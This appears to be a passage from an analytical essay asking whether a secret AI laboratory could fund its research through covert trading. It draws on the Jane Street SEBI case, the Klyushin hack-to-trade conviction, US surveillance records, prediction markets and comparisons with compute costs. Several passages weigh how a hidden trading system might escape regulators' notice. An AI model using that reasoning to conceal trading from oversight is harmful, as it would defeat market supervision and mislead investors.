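SEBI's choice of days also makes the trading look more reliably profitable than it may have been. SEBI started with Jane Street's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options, then looked for suspicious patterns on the expiry days among them. Only one of the 18 days came from outside that group. This method would miss any days when Jane Street traded the same way and lost money.

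The evidence for May 15, 2025, three months after the warning, is more mixed. SEBI says Jane Street bought aggressively to lift the Nifty, an index of 50 large companies. But when the firm bought Nifty futures that afternoon, it paid more than the previous trade's price 680 times and less 791 times.

### The appeal

Jane Street deposited the money by July 14, 2025, and SEBI lifted the trading ban a week later. SEBI also told the exchanges to keep watching the firm's positions until the investigation ends.

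In September 2025 Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal for access to documents. The tribunal isn't yet deciding whether the firm manipulated anything. Jane Street wants the two earlier reviews, SEBI's correspondence with the NSE, the hedge fund's complaint, and records showing who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI says it has already supplied more than 10 gigabytes of data and that the rest is confidential or irrelevant (Tiwari, 2025, *Sebi refuses more data to US trading firm Jane Street*).

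The earlier reviews would help Jane Street, but they may not settle the matter even if SEBI hands them over. The NSE's review covered only 16 of the 27 months, and the surveillance department's covered 17. Both were finished before the trades in May 2025.

After several postponements, the tribunal heard the last oral arguments in October 2026. On October 21 it reserved its decision for later (Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*). SEBI said its case was still under investigation. By then SEBI had held the money for fifteen months without any ruling on whether the trades were legal.

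### What exposed the strategy

Jane Street's large profits in one market were easy to find once officials looked, but there is no sign that the profits led anyone to look. The NSE had records of the firm's trades throughout, and the firm's best day came three months before the lawsuit, yet SEBI dates its own interest to the press reports.

Finding the owner was also easy. SEBI linked the four companies through their accounts, filings with an American regulator and the janestreet.com email addresses they had used to open trading accounts. An official who looked at only one company would have seen only part of the pattern, because the trading was spread across them. India doesn't let foreign investors buy and sell shares within the same day, so an Indian subsidiary made those trades, while most of the options profits went to a company in Singapore.

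Jane Street's profits were probably more controversial because of who was losing money. SEBI found that 91% of individual traders in Indian futures and options lost money in the year to March 2025, and that they lost more than 1 trillion rupees in total, about $12 billion (The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*). A firm that earned the same profit from thousands of shares around the world would not have had such an obvious group of victims.

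Jane Street's lawsuit against the departing traders did more damage to secrecy than the traders themselves. The Fashion Law's *The $1B Jane Street Clash Shows the High Stakes of Intangible Assets* points out that Jane Street relied on confidentiality agreements and didn't stop its staff from joining competitors. The lawsuit made public only the country, the type of contract and the size of the profit, but that was enough to interest SEBI. SEBI impounded a sum nearly four times the loss that Jane Street blamed on the two traders.

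SEBI might have investigated without the lawsuit, either because of the volatility it noticed in December or because of the rival's complaint. It also worked out the alleged method from trading records, without needing the blacked-out court filings. Nothing public shows that the pattern in SEBI's order is the strategy Jane Street called a secret.

The case is stronger evidence that a regulator can act against a trader long before anyone proves a crime. SEBI wrote that profits are "certainly not an indication of any illegality", though it used them to choose which days to examine. It issued the order without first hearing Jane Street's side and based it on what it considered probable.

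SEBI's lawyer has also told the tribunal that Jane Street must explain its trading strategies to the regulator. A laboratory with a secret AI might mind such a demand more than losing the money. But SEBI objected to a specific pattern, in which Jane Street bought shares in the morning and sold them in the afternoon. If a laboratory profited only from good forecasts, a regulator could still ask questions but would find it harder to justify freezing the profits.

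### What Jane Street earns openly

Jane Street had a record $39.6 billion of net trading revenue in 2025, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026). That is six times what Medallion makes in a typical year, although the comparison overstates the gap because Jane Street's revenue is measured before wages and other costs. In the first quarter of 2026, Jane Street made a profit of $10.3 billion on revenue of $16.1 billion.

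Jane Street's revenue for 2026 had passed $40 billion by the end of July, even though it lost $15 billion that month, its first losing month in ten years. Part of the loss came from its exposure to Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's fund (IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*). The revenue figure includes gains on stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic, so it overstates what the firm earns from trading alone.

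Jane Street's profits in India averaged about $1.9 billion a year over the period SEBI examined, or about 5% of the firm's total revenue in 2025.

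## Market surveillance and the Klyushin case

Vladislav Klyushin, a Moscow businessman, and four associates made about $90 million by trading on company results they had stolen before publication. When his bank asked how he did it, Klyushin credited a computer program that analysed public data. A laboratory with a secret AI could give the same answer truthfully, so investigators would need a way to distinguish trading on stolen information from trading on very good forecasts.

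### How the scheme worked

American companies report their results every quarter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Many use a filing agent, a firm that handles the paperwork, and upload a draft hours or days before the public announcement. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2021), Klyushin's associate Ivan Ermakov, a former Russian military intelligence officer, used passwords stolen from employees to get into two of these agents' systems. Between February 2018 and August 2020, the group traded ahead of more than 500 announcements, buying shares in companies that were about to report good results and selling short those about to report bad ones.

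*Brief for the United States* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2024) describes a typical trade. On October 24, 2018, the hackers downloaded Tesla's unpublished results at 5:18 a.m. About half an hour later, Klyushin and two others began buying Tesla shares. That afternoon he told two of his investors to "take a look at Tesla stock now and tomorrow". A few hours later, Tesla announced better results than analysts had expected, and the group sold at a profit.

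The SEC put the group's profits at $82.5 million or more, while prosecutors later said $93 million. Klyushin disputed the total. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Russian Businessman Found Guilty in $90 Million Hack-to-Trade Conspiracy* reports that the group invested about $9 million and made close to $100 million trading around company results, but lost close to $10 million on its other trades. That is a return of more than 900%, in a period when the American stock market returned just over 25%. The losses suggest that the group had no edge without the stolen documents.

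Even with the documents, the traders won only 68% of the time, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Sentencing Memorandum of the United States* (2023). In September 2019 they put $17.3 million into trades around the results of CrowdStrike, a computer security company, and lost $3.4 million. Like the players in the Elm Wealth experiment, they knew the news but still had to guess how the market would react, and so would an AI that predicted every company's earnings perfectly.

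### The statistical argument

Maxwell Clarke, an economist at the SEC, testified about three patterns in Klyushin's own trading. The most important was that 343 of his 356 earnings trades, or 96%, involved clients of the two hacked filing agents, Toppan Merrill and Donnelley Financial, although those firms handled only 44% of all earnings filings.

Clarke started from a null hypothesis, an assumption of no connection, in this case between Klyushin's choice of companies and the agent each company used. He then calculated how often a pattern this lopsided would occur if that assumption were true. This frequency is the p-value, and a very low one is a reason to reject the null hypothesis.

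He used a standard method called Fisher's exact test, which is easiest to see with small numbers. Suppose ten companies report their results, the hacked agents handle four of them, and a trader bets on three, all of them clients of the hacked agents. There are 120 ways to choose three companies out of ten, and only 4 of those ways use clients alone. The p-value is 4/120, or about 3%. In general, if n of N companies attract a bet and K of the N are clients, the chance that exactly k of the bets are on clients is

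C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The p-value adds up this chance for the observed k and for every higher one.

Klyushin made 356 bets, enough to distinguish a pattern from chance. If his choices had no connection to the agents, about 157 of the bets should have involved the agents' clients, with a standard deviation of about 9. The actual number was about 20 standard deviations higher. Clarke told the jury that this would happen by chance less than one time in a trillion.

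That was a cautious way to put it. If each trade were independent and had a 44% chance of involving a client, the probability would be roughly 1 in 10¹⁰². The trades weren't fully independent, because Klyushin traded some companies several times and a company tends to keep its filing agent. But if we count each of the 170 companies he traded only once, and assume that 96% of them were clients, the probability is still about 1 in 10⁴⁹.

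Clarke also looked at earnings surprises, which are results that differ from bank analysts' expectations. He left out the smallest quarter of them because small surprises affect prices less. On the rest, Klyushin's trades were in the right direction about 85% of the time. The probability of this was again less than one in a trillion if his trades had no connection with the surprises. When investigators had a record of a company's results being stolen from Donnelley and Klyushin traded on those results, all his trades on them came after the theft. Clarke put the probability of this at less than nine in a million.

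### What a tiny probability can't prove

The test's null hypothesis allows Klyushin to have chosen companies by any system unrelated to their filing agents. His lawyers misunderstood this when they objected that a test based on chance was the wrong one because his trading wasn't random.

They had a better point about how jurors might misread the number. A p-value is the probability of the pattern if there is no connection, but people easily mistake it for the probability that the defendant is innocent, an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. For example, a regulator might screen ten million accounts, ten of them belonging to thieves, with a test that catches every thief but wrongly flags one honest account in 100,000. The test would flag the ten thieves and about 100 honest people, so a flagged account would have only about a 9% chance of belonging to a thief.

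A probability of one in a trillion makes luck an implausible explanation, but a correlation can still have an innocent cause, as the U.S. Attorney's Office accepted. A trader who specialised in software companies, for example, would tend to trade in clients of whichever agents those companies preferred. The judge warned the jury that Clarke wouldn't say whether the prosecution's explanation was more likely than the defence's, and Clarke said he knew nothing about the hacking.

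Other evidence linked the trades to the thefts. Ermakov had updated his personal iTunes account from an internet address that was used four minutes later to log in to Donnelley's system and steal a company's results. Another trader had photographed unpublished results on his laptop screen. The best statistical evidence was the change in Klyushin's trading when the filing agents shut the hackers out. When Toppan Merrill did so in January 2020, he nearly stopped trading its clients' results, and when Donnelley did so that August, he nearly stopped trading earnings altogether. Losing access to the agents' systems wouldn't have affected a trader who could really forecast earnings.

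Swiss police arrested Klyushin on a skiing trip in March 2021, and a Boston jury convicted him in February 2023, when the other four were still at large. The judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $34,065,419, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Russian Businessman Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison*. But the American president commuted his sentence on July 26, 2024, and he went home in an exchange of about two dozen prisoners that also freed the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Evan Gershkovich (PBS NewsHour's *Russia frees Gershkovich and Whelan* (2024)). The conviction and the forfeiture order still stand, according to the SEC's *Vladislav Kliushin* (2025).

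### The program called Preston

Saxo Bank, a Danish broker where Klyushin had accounts, began asking about his well-timed trades in May 2019. In a recorded call in April 2020, he said his company had an application called Preston that collected data from public sources and recommended what to buy and sell.

The bank's staff were puzzled that a system meant for long-term performance was making such large short-term gains. When they later tried a demonstration version, it seemed only to present posts and news articles in a convenient form.

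Klyushin's clients were less curious. After one of them earned $989,000 on $500,000, Klyushin wrote to Ermakov: "They don't even ask why anymore." The group's members weren't good at interpreting company accounts and considered hiring an analyst, but they worried that the analyst would realise the documents were real.

The SEC's head of enforcement credited the agency's "powerful analytical tools" with exposing the scheme (Fortune (2021)). The broker had long been suspicious by then, and both filing agents had discovered the break-ins on their own. It isn't clear which clue came first, but the trading lasted about two and a half years.

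### What American regulators can see

Several agencies collect records of trading, and each record covers a different part of the picture:

| Record | Who has to report | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Brokers and exchanges, for orders in shares and options | The SEC, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body |
| Large-trader form (13H) | Anyone who trades 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month | The SEC; the trader's brokers receive an identification number |
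| Quarterly holdings list (13F) | Managers with at least $100 million in listed American shares | Everyone, up to 45 days after the quarter ends |
| Private-fund report (Form PF) | Registered advisers with at least $150 million in private funds; hedge fund advisers report in more detail from $1.5 billion | The SEC and other financial regulators, in confidence |
| Futures positions | Clearing brokers, every day, for accounts above a set size | The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC); the public sees weekly totals |
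| Suspicious activity report | Brokers, for suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more | The Treasury's financial crime office, law enforcement and regulators |

The futures rules descend from those in place during the Soviet grain purchases. For wheat, the reporting level has long been 150 contracts, or 750,000 bushels. The Soviets bought about 570 times that amount in the summer of 1972.

A laboratory trading its own money would have to file the large-trader form and the quarterly list once it crossed the limits for each. Form PF is for advisers who run private funds, so a company without such a fund generally wouldn't file it. In 2026 the SEC proposed changing Form PF's requirements for all filers.

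The Consolidated Audit Trail is the most powerful of these records. Before it existed, investigators had to piece together order records from many exchanges and brokers, which was slow and prone to error. The SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single database in 2012, and they finished it in July 2024. It follows each order from the moment a broker receives it until someone changes, cancels or fills it. The plan allowed for 58 billion records a day, but the actual volume has been much higher, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The SEC had expected the database to cost about $56 million a year, but its 2025 budget was over $248 million.

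The SEC has since made large changes to the Consolidated Audit Trail in response to complaints about cost and privacy. In February 2025 it let the exchanges stop collecting the names, addresses and birth years of American customers. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) also lets them stop collecting these details for foreigners and companies, and delete the ones they already hold. In March 2026 the SEC (2026) allowed them to delete all data older than three years. In November the SEC (2026) proposed to take over the database, with funding from Congress. Brokers would still report much the same information, according to The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

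The database still gives each customer the same anonymous number across the whole market (Mondaq's *The CAT's New Diet*). An investigator can therefore see that one customer used several brokers to buy shares before a string of takeovers. To learn the customer's name, the investigator sends the brokers a request through the "electronic blue sheet" system, which dates from the 1980s.

The three-year limit matters for the kind of trader Mollick has in mind. The database would have covered all of Klyushin's trading, since prosecutors charged him less than three years after his first trade. If a strategy ran for ten years, the database might hold only the last three, and investigators would depend on the brokers' own files for the rest.

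Brokers know the most about who a customer is. They have to check an individual's name, address, date of birth and identification number. If the customer is a company, they must also identify anyone who owns 25% or more and one person who controls it. When a broker reports a suspicious trade to the government, the law forbids the broker from telling the customer about the report.

Two recent changes have reduced what the government learns about owners from other sources. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from a new federal register of owners, and it has postponed until 2028 a rule that would require investment advisers to report suspicious activity too.

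European rules require more of brokers. Under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect in 2016, brokers must look for signs of insider dealing and manipulation and report them to the national regulator without delay. This duty covers trades of any size and orders that were never executed. Brokers also report each completed trade by the end of the next working day, with a code that identifies the client, so the regulator does not need to request the client's identity separately. Saxo was subject to these rules, and the SEC thanked the Danish regulator for its help.

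### Which advantages a trader may use

The main American rule on insider trading, Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, forbids deception. American law has no general ban on trading with better information than the other party. The Supreme Court has recognised two kinds of insider trading under Section 10(b). In the first, a company insider trades the company's shares without disclosing what they know, which deceives the shareholders to whom they owe a duty. In the second, an outsider secretly trades on information entrusted to them, which deceives the source.

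A forecast from public data, however accurate, involves neither kind of deception. The U.S. Attorney's Office told the appeals court that the law doesn't punish mere "structural disparities in information".

The law is nearly as permissive about trading on a firm's own plans. A laboratory that knows what its next model can do can bet against call-centre companies, because the information belongs to it and keeping quiet deceives nobody. Farmers and grain exporters routinely trade futures on knowledge of their own business. But the laboratory can't lie about a release to move a price, and if it has publicly traded shares, it can't trade them on important news that its shareholders don't have. It may also have promised a chip supplier or business partner to keep shared plans confidential.

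Its employees have much less freedom, as the case of Matthew Panuwat shows. Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, a maker of cancer drugs. In August 2016 he learned that Pfizer was about to buy the company. Within minutes he bought options on Incyte, a similar company that had no part in the deal, expecting investors to see it as the next target. Incyte's shares rose when the news came out, and he made about $107,000.

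Panuwat argued that he had no inside information about Incyte. The SEC answered that the information belonged to Medivation, whose rules barred employees from using it to trade its own shares or those of other companies. A California jury agreed with the SEC in April 2024, and the judge fined him three times his profit. Panuwat appealed. An AI researcher who bought options on a chipmaker the day before a big release by their laboratory would be in a similar position. Unlike the researcher, the laboratory can authorise its own trades.

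An AI company also holds a lot of information that belongs to its customers. If a customer uses the company's model to polish a draft earnings report, the company has the same kind of document that Klyushin stole from the filing agents. Trading on it would probably break the law, because customers usually share such documents expecting them to stay confidential. A company that trained its trading system on customers' conversations could therefore make otherwise lawful trades illegal, perhaps without any of its traders noticing.

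Trading on stolen information is the easiest case to judge morally, but it fits securities fraud law slightly awkwardly. Klyushin argued that he owed the filing agents no duty, so he couldn't have deceived them by staying silent. Prosecutors replied that the hackers had lied, because each use of a stolen password was a false claim to be an employee. They conceded that a break-in without any false claim of identity "might present a closer question" under Section 10(b). Such a break-in would still be hacking, which is a separate crime.

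### Funds that looked too good

Insider trading investigations start with trades, but the SEC has also tried starting with returns because it had missed the most famous case in which returns were a warning sign.

Bernard Madoff made no trades for his investors and paid earlier investors with newer investors' money. He told them that he bought shares in large American companies and used options to limit losses. One fund that invested with him reported losses in only seven of 174 months.

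Harry Markopolos, who analysed options for a firm in Boston, sent the SEC a series of warnings about Madoff from 2000 onwards. Some of his arguments were about the smoothness of the returns. His best argument was that Madoff managed so much money that the strategy needed more options than existed in the market. Anybody with public data could check this capacity argument, which is like the ones in the section on price impact.

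Renaissance Technologies, which had money with Madoff indirectly, reached a similar conclusion. In 2003 its staff worried in e-mails that his supposed trades didn't fit the options market. SEC examiners found the e-mails during a routine inspection of Renaissance in 2004. They then examined Madoff's firm and closed the examination without finding the fraud.

In a 2009 review of these failures, the SEC's inspector general counted six substantial complaints between 1992 and 2008 and found that no one at the agency had checked with an independent party whether Madoff's trades had taken place. Several investigators had suspected Madoff of a different offence, making real profits by trading ahead of his brokerage customers' orders. The fraud ended in December 2008 because too many investors wanted their money back.

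The Aberrational Performance Inquiry was the SEC's attempt to do better. Its staff compared hedge funds' reported returns with their stated strategies and other benchmarks, and looked more closely at funds that didn't fit. Robert Khuzami, then head of enforcement, told Congress in March 2011 that these included funds that steadily beat the market by about 3%. That is a low threshold, and Medallion would exceed it more than tenfold.

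The cases the SEC announced that December involved inflated valuations, misused money and false statements to investors. None concerned a fund whose suspiciously high profits were real. This makes sense, because the inquiry looked for returns that might be false, and a fund with real trades can prove its returns from its brokers' records. The inquiry also relied on what funds tell investors, and a laboratory that traded only its own money would have no outside investors.

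### Would regulators notice lawful skill?

A successful forecaster would soon look statistically impossible. By the square-root rule from the section on Medallion, a trader who wins a share p of n bets is 2(p − ½)√n standard deviations above the average for coin tosses. One in a trillion corresponds to about seven standard deviations, which gives:

| Share of bets won | Bets before luck becomes a one-in-a-trillion explanation |
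|---|---|
| 85% (Klyushin on larger surprises) | about 100 |
| 68% (the group's win rate) | about 380 |
| 60% | about 1,240 |
| 50.75% (Mercer's figure for Medallion) | about 220,000 |

A fund that makes a million independent trades a year would pass the last threshold within about three months. Many ordinary firms also have results too good to be explained by luck alone. Virtu Financial, a high-speed market maker, disclosed in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. If improbable success were enough to start an investigation, regulators would have to investigate nearly every good trading firm.

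Investigators look for a reason behind traders' success. In an earlier case, over the hacking of its own filing system, the SEC said its analysis had "exposed the common element behind their success". A common element might be a law firm, a bank or a filing agent that had the confidential information before each trade. A lawful forecaster's winning trades wouldn't share such a source, except by coincidence.

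A superhuman earnings forecaster would reproduce only one of Clarke's three patterns, the 85% success rate on surprises. That could well be enough to interest a broker or the SEC, since both look closely at trades made just before announcements. An AI that traded on tiny edges in thousands of everyday price movements would be less likely to appear in such a search, although its orders would still be in the audit trail.

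If a broker or regulator did ask, it would probably want to know, as Saxo did, who owned the account and why the trades were so well timed. A laboratory could say that it had a very good program. Unlike Klyushin, it could prove this by showing dated forecasts and the public data behind them, or by running the system on new data while officials watched. But a convincing demonstration would reveal the AI that the laboratory wanted to hide.

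This would not necessarily make the secret public. SEC investigations are normally confidential, and the agency rarely announces that it has found nothing wrong, so rivals might never learn the secret. However, a regulator that suspects misconduct can also act publicly, as SEBI did against Jane Street. Either way, some officials would know that a private company had a system far better than Wall Street's analysts, and they might consider that much more important than the trades.

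### Crypto and prediction markets

Regulators can see a stock trader's orders, but the public can't. On a decentralised crypto exchange, where software matches buyers and sellers, every trade is recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read. Users need a digital wallet but usually don't have to prove their identity. Large American crypto exchanges such as Coinbase are closer to ordinary brokers, since they check who their customers are and keep most trades in their own records.

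A public ledger shows everyone a wallet's orders and profits but identifies the owner only by a string of letters and numbers. Once somebody connects that string to a person, for example through an exchange that has checked the person's identity, the wallet's whole history is linked to that person. The owner's identity may then become public, whereas only a few officials learn the identity of a broker's client who loses anonymity.

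Kalshi, a prediction market regulated by the CFTC, checks its customers' identities. Polymarket, another prediction market, has let people trade on its international exchange with only a crypto wallet, and records their bets on a blockchain.

For example, in the days before American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, a new Polymarket account staked about $33,000, mostly on Maduro losing power by the end of January. It made more than $400,000. Strangers spotted the bets in the public record almost at once, but couldn't tell from it who had placed them. In April, federal prosecutors in New York charged an American soldier involved in the operation, alleging that he had used classified information to place bets.

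The account attracted attention because it was new, bet on very little else, and placed winning bets just before a surprise raid. Someone who had lawfully predicted the raid from public clues would have had the same betting record and faced the same suspicion.

Market depth is the other limit. Bitcoin can absorb large orders, but smaller cryptocurrencies can't, and most prediction markets are tiny. Daily trading in all Kalshi and Polymarket contracts combined is far smaller than daily trading in Nvidia's shares. To match the $6.6 billion that Medallion makes in a typical year, a forecaster would need about 16,500 wins the size of the Maduro bet, or 45 a day.

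## What trading profits could pay for in AI

Suppose an AI laboratory trades as successfully as the Medallion fund and nobody notices. The effect of the profits on AI depends on how soon they arrive and whether the laboratory can spend them without being discovered.

### A ten-year budget

Say the laboratory puts $1 billion into a fund that earns 60% a year after costs, a little less than Medallion's 66% before fees. It reinvests everything until the fund reaches $10 billion, roughly the size at which Renaissance holds Medallion, and from then on it spends the profits. Reaching that limit takes

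years = ln(limit / starting capital) / ln(1 + yearly return)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With these numbers, that is ln 10 / ln 1.6, or 4.9 years. A laboratory that started with $100 million would need 9.8 years. At the limit the fund makes $6 billion a year, or $6.6 billion if it matches Medallion's 66%.

The table halves and doubles each assumption in turn:

| Assumption changed | Years to reach the limit | Yearly profit at the limit | Money to spend within ten years |
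|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | $6 billion | $31 billion |
| Return of 30% | 8.8 | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| Return of 120% | 2.9 | $12 billion | $85 billion |
| Start with $500 million | 6.4 | $6 billion | $22 billion |
| Start with $2 billion | 3.4 | $6 billion | $39 billion |
| Limit of $5 billion | 3.4 | $3 billion | $20 billion |
| Limit of $20 billion | 6.4 | $12 billion | $44 billion |

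The return matters most, because a higher return shortens the wait and raises the profit afterwards. Halving the return reduces the money the laboratory makes by almost nine tenths.

Over a single year, though, the limit doesn't matter, and profit depends as much on the starting capital as on the return. A laboratory with a one-year lead and $1 billion makes $600 million. To make $6 billion in that year, it would need to start with $10 billion, which a secret laboratory would struggle to raise.

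A 25% tax on each year's profit would cut the ten-year total by nearly half, from $31 billion to $17 billion. The fund would grow by 45% a year, take 6.2 years to reach the limit, and then pay out $4.5 billion a year.

Better forecasts raise both the return and the limit, so the two aren't independent. Doubling the edge can bring up to eight times the profit, but a trader who stays hidden by keeping to 1% of a day's volume gains less. In the example from the section on price impact, raising the edge from 0.3% to 0.6% increases that trader's profit to only 2.8 times its earlier level.

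### What the money would buy

A single training run is the smallest expense on a laboratory's list. The one for DeepSeek's V4 cost $500 million or more, though that figure is unconfirmed. A laboratory also pays for failed experiments, staff, and the computers that run its finished models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*.

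Spending on computing has since grown enormously. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that the company earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing that quarter. Together, these figures imply that it spent about $9.9 billion on computing in three months.

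CNA's *Nebius furthers European expansion with $10 billion AI data centre in Finland* describes a 310-megawatt data centre with an estimated value of more than $10 billion. After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the combined capital spending planned for 2026 by the largest technology companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, at about $725 billion.

| Expense | Cost | Time to earn it at $6.6 billion a year |
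|---|---|---|
| A training run like V4's | over $500 million | about four weeks |
| Anthropic's computing in 2025 | $7.33 billion | 13 months |
| Anthropic's computing, July to September 2026 | about $9.9 billion | 18 months |
| A 310-megawatt data centre | over $10 billion | 18 months |
| Four companies' capital spending in 2026 | about $725 billion | 110 years |

In 2025, a secret fund as profitable as Medallion could have paid for nearly all of Anthropic's computing. By the third quarter of 2026, a year of its profits would have covered only two months of that computing. If a laboratory waited five years for its fund to grow, the cost of staying at the frontier might grow faster than the fund.

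### Trading or selling

Anthropic's sales offer a test of Mollick's claim that trading beats selling access. In May 2026 Anthropic put its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, above $47 billion (Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*). By October 31 it had reached about $81 billion (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), twelve times what Medallion makes in a typical year.

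In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion but an operating loss of more than $8 billion, so anyone who owned a fund like Medallion would have made more that year by trading covertly than by selling AI as Anthropic did. In the first half of 2026 the company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* explains that this came largely from a rise in the value of bonds that investors can convert into its shares, so most of the loss wasn't money Anthropic had spent.

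The third quarter gives a fairer comparison. PYMNTS reports an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which works out to about $1.85 billion for the quarter, or $7.4 billion a year at that rate. By this measure, selling AI to the public earned slightly more than Medallion does. The measure is generous, because adjusted profit usually excludes some real costs, such as shares given to staff.

Profit is also a slightly odd measure here, because Anthropic's profit is what remains after it has paid for research with customers' money, whereas the secret trader would have to pay for research out of its profit. If, say, half of Anthropic's computing went to research and the rest served customers, that research cost about $20 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, or three times Medallion's profit.

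Open sales also attract investors, some of whom valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026. At that valuation, selling 5% of the company would raise $75 billion, more than eleven years of Medallion's profits. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has also signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Suppliers can see Anthropic's sales, and they would be unlikely to accept promises on that scale from a company with no visible customers.

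So Mollick's claim would have been right about 2025, but it looks wrong for late 2026 unless the secret system trades much better than Medallion. Selling older models while trading with the newest one seems more realistic for a laboratory than giving up sales. But $6.6 billion would add only about 10% to Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and customers who found out might wonder whether the laboratory was trading on their documents.

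### XTX Markets and the loop from profit to computing power

A trader with better forecasts can spend its profits on computing power, train better models, and use them to earn more. XTX Markets, a London firm that the mathematician Alex Gerko founded in 2015, is the best-documented example of a company trying this openly.

XTX trades about $250 billion a day with some 250 employees, no outside investors and no traders in the usual sense. Its employees look after models that predict prices from milliseconds to hours ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *The Billionaire Math Geek Who Turned AI Into a Money-Printing Machine*.

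XTX Markets' three main British companies made a profit of £1.71 billion ($2.3 billion) on net revenue of £3.93 billion in 2025, according to company accounts cited in *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025* (Chmiel, 2026). These figures exclude a Singapore company that has earned about as much revenue as the British ones in the past.

In January 2025, XTX Markets (2025) announced that it would spend more than €1 billion on data centres in Kajaani, northern Finland, because its need for computing power had "outgrown available leasing options". It already had more than 25,000 graphics chips. The servers for the first building cost about $549 million before any disputed extras, roughly a quarter of the yearly profit of XTX's British companies.

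For the loop to keep accelerating, each doubling of computing power has to at least double the profit. Because of price impact, profit grows at most with the cube of the edge, so the edge would have to rise by at least 26% with each doubling (1.26³ ≈ 2). A trader who keeps to 1% of the daily volume would need a larger rise, for example 56% from a starting edge of 0.3%.

Only the firms themselves could know how much edge extra computing power gives them, and XTX's growth doesn't settle the question. Its revenue rose by 43% in 2025, yet the company's announcement of January 2025 and the Hindustan Times article of April 2026 both put its chip count at around 25,000. XTX may have swapped old chips for faster ones in between. However, City AM's *Alex Gerko's XTX paid more than £500m in corporation tax in 2025* describes the firm as a major beneficiary of volatile markets that year, which would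 raise profits without any improvement in the models.

### Chips and electricity take time

XTX had trouble getting hardware even though it had the money. It agreed to buy 1,680 servers from Dell in November 2025, and it paid $5 million extra to protect itself against price rises. Dell delayed delivery by two months and then asked for another $62 million to $70 million because components had become more expensive, and XTX sued. Irish Examiner's *Dell sued over $70m price increase for data centre servers* reports that Dell disputes XTX's claims and wasn't willing to lose tens of millions on the deal.

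XTX's data centre took nearly two years to build. Construction had begun by January 2025, and the centre was running by late November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Квант-трейдеры XTX Markets запустили в Финляндии собственный ЦОД мощностью 22,5 МВт* (2026). XTX plans to open a second building in 2027 and a third in 2028. At that pace, a laboratory with a one-year lead would lose it before its data centre was ready, even if it started building on the day of its first profit. It could rent computing capacity instead, but only if someone had enough spare chips.

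Electricity may take the longest to secure. XTX complained that permits for the land under new power lines used to take months and now take years. It has also said that proposed changes to electricity tax make its longer-term plans uncertain (A-Team Insight's *XTX Markets Commissions YIT for Second Kajaani Data Centre Build*). In a survey by the European Data Centre Association, 67% of operators named access to electricity as their main problem for the next three years (ServerNews' *В обход FLAPD*).

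XTX has a data centre with 22.5 megawatts for its computers, 5% of the roughly 450 megawatts in all of Finland's data centres in 2026 (Helsinki Times, *Data centres set to consume nearly a fifth of Finland's electricity*, 2026). Anthropic's agreements with its suppliers cover more than 10 gigawatts of new capacity, over 400 times as much as XTX's data centre. One of the most profitable trading firms in the world is therefore a minor buyer of computing capacity by the standards of AI laboratories.

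### Could a stronger AI earn far more?

Defenders of Mollick's idea can reply that Medallion is the wrong comparison, because a superhuman AI could trade in far more markets. If it found ten times as many opportunities of the same size, it could make $66 billion a year.

It would also need ten times the capital. A fund that starts with $1 billion and grows by 60% a year takes another 4.9 years to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion, so a higher limit helps little at first. The AI would need higher returns as well, or an owner who was already very rich.

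The trading firm XTX already forecasts prices for more than 50,000 shares, bonds, currencies and other instruments. If its Singapore company still earns about as much as the British ones, the group's revenue is around $10 billion, or less than 0.02% of the value of everything it trades. Citadel Securities, another large trading firm, had $9.7 billion of trading revenue in 2024, according to Global Trading's *XTX Markets’ profits skyrocket in 2024*. An AI that took over all the income of XTX, Citadel Securities, Medallion and Jane Street would have about $66 billion a year before costs, if Jane Street's share is taken as its record 2025 revenue.

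A superhuman forecaster might exceed this ceiling by profiting from price movements that nobody can predict today. But an AI that earned money at other firms' expense would be difficult to hide from them. When Jane Street's profits in India halved, it suspected a competitor within weeks.

The other, more convincing reply is that some actors need much less money. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's first three years out of an income far below Medallion's. A laboratory whose secret includes a cheaper way to train models could do a lot with $6 billion a year. Secret trading could therefore be very valuable to a small laboratory that wants to avoid outside investors, even if it would hardly matter to a company the size of Alphabet.

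A government might also need less than the technology companies spend, but it can draw on taxes and secret budgets. It would probably gain most from trading if it were short of foreign currency, for example because of sanctions.

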